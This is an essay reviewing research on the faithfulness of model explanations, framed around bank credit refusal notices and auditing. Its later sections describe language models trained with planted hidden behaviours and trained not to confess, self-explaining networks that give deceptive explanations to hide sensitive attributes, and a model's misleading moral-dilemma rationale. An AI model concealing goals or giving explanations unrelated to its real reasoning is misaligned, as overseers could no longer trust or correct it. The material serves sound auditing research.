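They attribute most disagreement about faithfulness to different specifications. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and one can judge accuracy only against a definite claim. A bare list of reasons doesn't provide one, so the general requirement to be faithful is incomplete until the explanation's use determines the claim.

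The case against rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker than the case against faulty instruments. Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight metrics they rewrote evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on original and altered inputs, so the metrics share a standard of accuracy. But their framework covers only metrics that work this way. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation holds a rival concept, and the experiments on rerouting in image classifiers show that the two standards can give different answers. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this view is possible and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. The limit matters little for refusal notices, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision.

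They propose three kinds of grounds for filling in the missing claim. *Explanatory* grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it explains. *Institutional* grounds are the rules about what the explanation must disclose. *Normative* grounds are the purposes that disclosure serves.

### The choice of reference profile

The choice of reference can change which reason comes first even in an additive model, as with the two investments. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the log-odds of default by 0.1 and each recent inquiry raises it by 0.2. An applicant has two years of history and six inquiries.

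| Reference profile | Contribution of credit history | Contribution of inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent: 20 years, no inquiries | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Just approved: 3 years, 1 inquiry | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The applicant's main weakness is a short credit history when compared with an excellent customer, but it is almost entirely their credit inquiries when compared with someone the bank barely accepted.

All three kinds of grounds favour a reference near the approval line. The notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, so it is natural to compare that application with one that passed. One acceptable method in the official interpretation is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how their application differed from one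 that was good enough to pass, rather than from an excellent one.

In Nair and colleagues' example, the 25% threshold corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, the first applicant's log-odds are −0.88, and the reference's are −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divides up a difference of 3.24, about 93% of which lies between the threshold and the reference. Credit age and inquiries each contribute more than five times that 0.22 gap. If those factors hardly interact, as the paper's plots suggest, bringing either one to the reference's level would have been enough for approval. The split of 59% to 36% describes how the applicant differs from a very safe customer, and the order of the two reasons could change with a closer reference.

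Nair and colleagues' procedure works with any approved reference, and they discuss several. They describe the common practice of using the best possible values or values close to them, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. The nearest point on the approval line would show the applicant the smallest change needed for approval, but the line is an estimate, and a reference that differs for every applicant is hard to explain to customers. The average of applicants just above the line would at least be the same for everyone.

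The law doesn't require this choice, however. The official interpretation also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants and allows other methods. Shanklin and colleagues have shown that a reference near the approval cutoff is the best-supported option, but they haven't shown that a bank using another one breaks the rules.

### Two factors that count only together

The grounds conflict when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

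| Factor | Shapley contribution | Drop in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect of 4 equally between the first two factors. A notice with two reasons then lists delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the score more. If the applicant is 3.5 above the approval line, correcting the utilisation figure alone would get the loan approved, but correcting only one of the listed factors would not. If the bank had the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

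Ranking the factors by the last column isn't a good replacement, because it would put both credit history and utilisation on the notice, though correcting both lowers the score no further than correcting one. The next table shows three measures for possible notices, using the log-odds as the score.

| Reasons named | Mean Shapley contribution (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
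|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | **4** |
| Credit history and delinquency | 2.5 | **7** | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice that the Wells Fargo procedure would select also has the best sufficiency. The notice with the best comprehensiveness names delinquency and one of the interacting factors, which is the best advice for an applicant who can fix two things. The metrics conflict as they did in the four-feature example with three winners, but here each winner is a notice that a bank might send.

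Dividing joint effects avoids counting the same 4 points twice, and it makes sense if "principal reasons" are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the difference in score. But Regulation B doesn't define them that way. The lender doesn't have to report the size of any contribution, and the ban on omitting a principal reason doesn't help to decide which reasons are principal. The educational purpose favors single corrections, but a notice based on them would name neither problem at the OR bank, where either one is enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting identifies a purpose against which a bank must justify its treatment of interactions, but doesn't supply a rule.

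That leaves much of the metric undecided. Shanklin and colleagues examine only which inputs to compare. They leave the other two choices for future work: how to judge each response and how to combine the judgements.

### Reasons that are faithful but unrelated to default

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that faithfulness to the model is often the wrong target. Their argument rests on *suppressor variables*, inputs that have no association with the variable the model is trained to predict but help it remove noise from another input.

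Suppose default depends on how much people earn relative to others in their region, but the application form asks only for income. Income is the sum of the regional wage level and the applicant's earnings relative to that level. A good model subtracts the wage level from income, even though the wage level has no association with default. For an applicant from a high-wage region, lowering the wage level while holding income fixed would reduce the predicted risk, so a Shapley calculation could list the wage level among the reasons for refusal. But if the applicant moved to a low-wage region and kept the same relative earnings, their income would fall too, and the model's score would not change.

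Haufe and colleagues show that removing a suppressor makes a model less accurate, so faithfulness metrics based on removal approve of attributions that highlight it. The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate retraining had this structure as well. As a necessary condition for several common uses of explanations, Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property*. If a method marks feature $j$ as important, the feature must be associated with the target $y$:

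$$\phi_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y .$$

Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and several other popular methods can all violate this.

They propose that researchers find out what information a user needs, turn that need into a formal criterion, and then test methods against it with proofs and with data whose correct explanation is known, rather than apply a single standard to every explanation. This is close to choosing a metric by purpose but more demanding, because researchers can show that a method fails a formal criterion, while a purpose described in words can support almost any metric that sounds suitable.

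For refusal notices, the property is too strict for disclosing the lender's reasons but useful for advising the applicant. The law requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, so a lender that scored the regional wage level can't leave it out merely because it is unrelated to default. But reading about it doesn't help an applicant become a better credit risk. Formalising both purposes would expose the conflict between them without settling which should prevail. It would also be difficult, because predicting the effects of real-world changes generally requires knowing the causes behind the data, which Haufe and colleagues acknowledge are rarely known.

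In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a related case about research priorities. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% proposed new methods, 56% reported testing faithfulness and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of just 25.

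Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Moshkovitz and colleagues think that clear goals and tests should take priority over new methods, though they don't want work on those methods to stop. Deep learning succeeded with methods that came long before any theory, but they argue that it had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has no such signal. The disagreement among faithfulness metrics supports their argument, since a new attribution method can do better on one metric and worse on another.

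They agree with Shanklin and colleagues that tests should match an explanation's stated objective, but they don't think a good argument for the match is enough. They would accept a metric as a stand-in for usefulness only after an experiment with people has shown that it predicts success at the task. For credit refusal notices, that would mean testing whether applicants who receive the reasons that score highest on a metric find more errors or qualify sooner. Shanklin and colleagues offer no such evidence for any treatment of interactions.

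### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) study graph neural networks, which classify graphs, or networks of connected points, such as molecules. Each point repeatedly updates its state using messages from its neighbours. An explanation is a part of the graph, and they call it *strictly faithful* if changing the rest of the graph never affects the output and changing the explanation always does.

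Some of these networks are *injective*, meaning that they keep different inputs distinct at every step, so any change to the input graph reaches the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for these networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole graph's classification is the whole graph. This explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, so it provides no information about the network.

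A credit model with a small weight on every input would have the same problem, because a strictly faithful notice would have to list the entire application. But the argument depends on a definition that counts every change in output, however small. Azzolin and colleagues note that accepting slightly less than strict faithfulness can give more informative explanations, and a notice limited to *principal* reasons does this. Their result also doesn't apply to modular networks, in which one part selects a piece of the graph and another classifies only that piece. The result is a good argument against pursuing perfect faithfulness regardless of purpose, but notices can still be required to name the main factors correctly.

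Another of their results is more troubling for notices, because it shows that several common metrics don't penalise padding. These metrics delete the whole explanation and measure how much the output changes, much as comprehensiveness does, so adding irrelevant parts to the explanation doesn't change the score. A notice naming debt and ten factors that didn't matter would score as well as one naming debt alone. Randomly deleting a fixed share of the explanation doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, explanations made of the top 30% of connections scored 18 on such a metric and those made of the top 90% scored 21, where higher is better. On a version that deletes the same number of connections from every explanation, they scored 54 and 34, so the padding was penalised. The official interpretation deals with padding more simply, by discouraging notices with more than four reasons.

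### Convenient metrics and public justification

If the purpose of an explanation determines the right metric, a bank that states its own purpose has considerable freedom in choosing the metric. It also chooses the reference, the grouping of inputs and the number of reasons. In the example with four problems, merging credit history and utilisation into one factor, "credit profile", would give that factor a contribution of 4 and put it first on the notice. Keeping them separate gives each a contribution of 2, and a notice with two reasons would omit both. A bank that preferred not to mention either could therefore keep them separate, without changing the model, the reference or the use of Shapley values.

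Haufe and colleagues note that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by choosing the metric. Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing which alterations a metric allows can turn a very good result into a very bad one. They conclude that banks and other providers must not withhold these settings, because a faithfulness result means little to anyone who doesn't know them.

Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that graph networks that produce their own explanations can give ones entirely unrelated to how they classify. Such explanations can arise by accident, but an attacker can also plant them to hide the use of sensitive attributes. The researchers designed a new metric that reliably flags both kinds, but a lender free to choose its own metric would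 not have to use it.

Shanklin and colleagues propose reporting the metric's specification together with its justification. In the credit case, a bank would publish its reference profile, its grouping of inputs and its treatment of interactions, with reasons for each. If the bank had to do this before making its decisions, it could not choose a reference for each applicant after seeing which reasons each one produced. Outsiders with access to the model could also recalculate the reasons under another grouping. A bank that used an excellent customer as its reference would have to defend that choice against the arguments for using a profile near the approval line.

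Publication would help less with interactions, because a bank can reasonably defend more than one rule for handling them and choose the one that suits it. An applicant who receives only a list of reasons cannot notice this, and an auditor can object only by appealing to a purpose that the bank may weigh differently. To remove that discretion, someone other than the bank would have to choose the rule. The CFPB's interpretation already gives two acceptable ways to choose principal reasons, and the CFPB could add an example in which two factors matter only in combination.

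## Whether explanations help people predict a model or find its faults

A bank choosing reasons for a refusal notice has to decide how to treat interactions between features. Someone overseeing a model can instead test whether people who read an explanation predict the model's behaviour on new, realistic inputs better than people who don't, or whether they are better at finding a fault that researchers have planted. Neither test requires choosing a baseline or removing features, so both avoid most of the disputes about faithfulness metrics.

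### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the prediction test to language models' explanations of their own answers. For example, the model being explained, which they call the reference model, reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, receives the description and the decision. It then predicts the reference model's decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

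If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

A gain of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that it made the predictions worse.

The new inputs are real records from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, which Mayne and colleagues turned into short texts. In most of the datasets, they paired each record with others that differed in at most two features. When two features change, the predictor sometimes has to know how they combine. Words can describe this better than an attribution can, for example when either of an applicant's problems would have been enough for a refusal.

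Mayne and colleagues tested 18 reference models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs. The table shows ten of the models, with accuracy averaged over the predictors. The last column counts the pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these cases highly misleading.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
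|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
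| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, and for the best ones they removed about a third of the errors. The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, usefulness showed no clear trend with size.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. Asked whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, it chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

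The highly misleading rate probably overstates how often explanations do harm, because it also counts pairs that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. Randomness in a model's answers could also account for many of the 7.4% of pairs that every predictor got wrong. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B the same questions repeatedly and found that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to each one could reach an NSG of only 77.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. Randomness can't explain most of the remaining errors, though, since accuracy with explanations was only 81%.

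### How much the model's own explanation adds

Predictors might benefit from any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the reference model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues took the top three models in each family and replaced each of their explanations with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG, model's own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
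|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than other models' explanations in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But other models' explanations provided 88 to 95% of the benefit. This may be because these models judge patients and employees by similar criteria, so another model's explanation can be largely true of the reference model. It may also be because a plausible explanation helps whether or not it is true. Giving the predictors plausible but false explanations would help separate these possibilities.

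Explanations may help partly by reassuring predictors that the reference model's original answer still holds. Without an explanation, predictors too often expected the model to change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change for 17 to 39% of pairs, compared with 12 to 20% after reading the explanation.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% for the weakest predictor and from 79.4% to 84.2% for the strongest. The strongest predictor was more accurate without explanations than the weakest was with them, so high accuracy alone is not evidence that an explanation helps, and a comparison without the explanation is essential.

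### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can fail this test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods cannot, in general, support such predictions. The result covers any method with two properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and in an additive model each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME.

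Shapley values give debt and credit history ½ each at both the AND bank and the OR bank, but clearing the debt would reverse the refusal only at the AND bank. An applicant who knows only these attributions can't tell whether clearing the debt would be enough.

The theorem concerns small changes to a feature that varies continuously. Suppose someone must decide from the attributions whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the refusal score. Let $p$ be the chance that their rule gives the right answer for a model whose score would rise, and $q$ the same chance for a model whose score would fall, in each case for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

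$$p + q \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin (½ + ½) and always answering "lower" (0 + 1) both total 1 without using the attributions. "No better than guessing" therefore means that no way of reading the attributions has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring them. It doesn't mean that SHAP gives the wrong answer half the time on the models people use.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the models are flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and differently further away, as ordinary neural networks are. One can then change the model's behaviour closer to the baseline, without changing it near the applicant, until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linear models are not this flexible, and attributions give the right answer for them.

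Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They then used the explanations to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did much better than chance on the images, but this is weak evidence because each feature was a single pixel.

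These failures come partly from using SHAP to predict the effects of small changes to the applicant's features, when SHAP measures contributions relative to the baseline. But people use attributions to decide what an applicant should change, and even an exact Shapley value can be useless for that.

The theorem is compatible with the gains from language models' explanations, because those explanations are in words and Mayne and colleagues measured an average over particular models and records. They acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

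### Asking the model directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. To find out whether a feature affects the score, an auditor can try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the original and see whether the score ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the test never raises a false alarm about a feature with no effect, and detects a real effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

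$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and exceeding 90% detection for ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs. An auditor also rarely knows $L$ for a neural network.

When a model is easy to query directly, an explanation is useful mainly for suggesting which queries to make. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) recommends having a language model propose what a medical model may be doing and a program check each proposal on the model. In its tests on 24 models with planted flaws, the language model found nearly every flaw using queries alone, as did a purpose-written script. The prompt had named the three kinds of flaw to look for,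 so the tests don't show how well a language model would do without that information.

### A close copy that misses what makes the network accurate

Another way to predict a model is to train a simple copy of it, called a surrogate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those outputs but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%.

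A surrogate can match a network this closely and still lose the network's advantage over a linear model, because that advantage is small. The network explained 9 percentage points more of the variance in costs than the linear model did, and the 8% of its outputs that the surrogate missed could account for nearly all of that difference.

Some of this result follows from the algebra. No linear surrogate can beat the best linear model of the data. If both are least-squares fits, assessed on the data used to fit them, then

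$$R^2_{\text{surrogate}} = R^2_{\text{linear}} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{lin}}^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in costs $y$ that each explains, and $e_{\text{lin}}$ is the part of the network's error that a linear function of the inputs could correct. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would require 0.11 of the network's 0.13 of unexplained variance to be of this kind. That would be odd for a well-trained network, so the size of the gap may owe something to how the models were fitted or to differences between training and test data.

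Eshbaugh's second example doesn't have this problem. He trained a network on Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and in the richest tenth, with a share of about 0.65 in both. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle but 0.086 lower in the richest tenth, because the network had become unreliable there. An overseer who checked only how well the surrogate matched the network would have missed this change.

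Both examples are reasons not to treat faithfulness as evidence that a model is right. They don't undermine faithfulness as a description of the model, because a faithful copy is supposed to reproduce a bad model's mistakes. Similarly, in the clinical audit, only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships that the language model proposed held in later patients. Much of what a flexible model contains beyond the established risk factors is noise, and an accurate description includes that noise.

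### People looking for planted faults

If researchers train a model to rely on something irrelevant, they know what a useful explanation should reveal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave the training images for one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

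They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for faulty classifiers.

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
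| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective because people who didn't know what to look for never clearly rejected a faulty model. The figures are slightly more favourable, since people with heatmaps gave sound classifiers a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a 3, whereas people without any explanation gave both a 4. But a 3 is neutral and would not keep a faulty model out of use. People were also unsure in an earlier experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which used dogs on bamboo backgrounds and birds against the sky.

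Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps also raise false alarms, often highlighting the tag even for models that ignored it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained classifiers on three versions of the photographs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats only in the first version. Classifiers trained on that version used it, as shown by the fall in their AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative.

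All five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark, whatever the classifier had learned. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, and whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, such as the one that ranked first in Tomsett and colleagues' comparison. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark pushed the classifier towards "dog". Even so, someone who saw the watermark in such a heatmap would have identified the planted fault correctly, but would have been just as confident of finding it in a classifier that didn't have the fault.

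Heatmaps may contain information that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a classifier could detect from a model's explanations whether the model relied on a planted cue, even when the image lacked the cue and the explanation showed no visible sign of it. But the classifier had been trained on examples from both kinds of model, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have.

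In other cases the explanation is unnecessary. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human participants with a trained network that had to detect mislabelled training data. The network succeeded more than 95% of the time when given the model's predictions, but only 50 to 65% of the time when given heatmaps. If a study had shown people both and recorded only their success, the heatmaps would have seemed useful even though the predictions were enough.

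Explanations can also make people worse at predicting a model or finding its faults. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw uninformative heatmaps predicted a classifier less accurately than people who saw none. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Of 28 people who saw little more than its predictions, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also saw true but irrelevant information, such as the model's overall accuracy. Nobody in any group described the model's rule fully correctly.

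People who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and were more satisfied with the explanation. The experiment shows that users' satisfaction is a bad substitute for checking whether they found the fault. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the importance of each feature, so we can't conclude that an accurate attribution would have failed.

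### Automated auditors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in language models, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They produced 56 models by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then using a weaker or a stronger method to teach the models not to confess.

An automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

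| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all had a second model supplying varied prompts. Without that help, they did no better than chat alone.

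Tools that explain or alter a model's internal state helped with only some models. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One reason is that evidence doesn't always lead to the right guess. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles.

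In one test, a newer tool helped an auditor find a model's hidden motivation more often than other methods did, but most attempts still failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which turns a model's internal state into text. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes the test, which used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that made it put chocolate into every recipe, among other odd things. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives the success rate as 12 to 15%, four to five times that of the comparison methods.

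Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. The planting method also matters. Average success across tools ranged from 51% for the easiest group of models to 22% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which scores interpretability tools by how much they help another model predict behaviour, also leaves open whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The same doubt applies to tests of faithfulness metrics that use edited facts.

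### From one question to another

If two features always change together in realistic inputs, such as debt and monthly repayments, testing on those inputs can't show which one a model uses. If a credit model uses only debt but its explanation names the repayments, someone who believes the explanation will still predict the model's decisions well on those inputs. But an applicant who extended the loan to lower the repayments would not change the model's decision.

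An auditor usually has to test the model on an invented applicant to expose the error. But a model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so tests on artificial inputs alone cannot certify the model.

How much explanations help also varies with the subject and with how much the new input differs from the original. Mayne and colleagues measured an average gain across models of 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. One Gemma model had a gain of 33.7% overall, but its explanations made predictions worse on the dilemmas, where its gain was −30.4%. For Qwen 3 32B, the gain shrank as more features differed between the original record and the new one.

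Explanations can also help or hinder the search for a model's faults. In *AuditBench*, summaries of automated test conversations helped the auditor discover that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37 because they distracted it from questions it would otherwise have asked.
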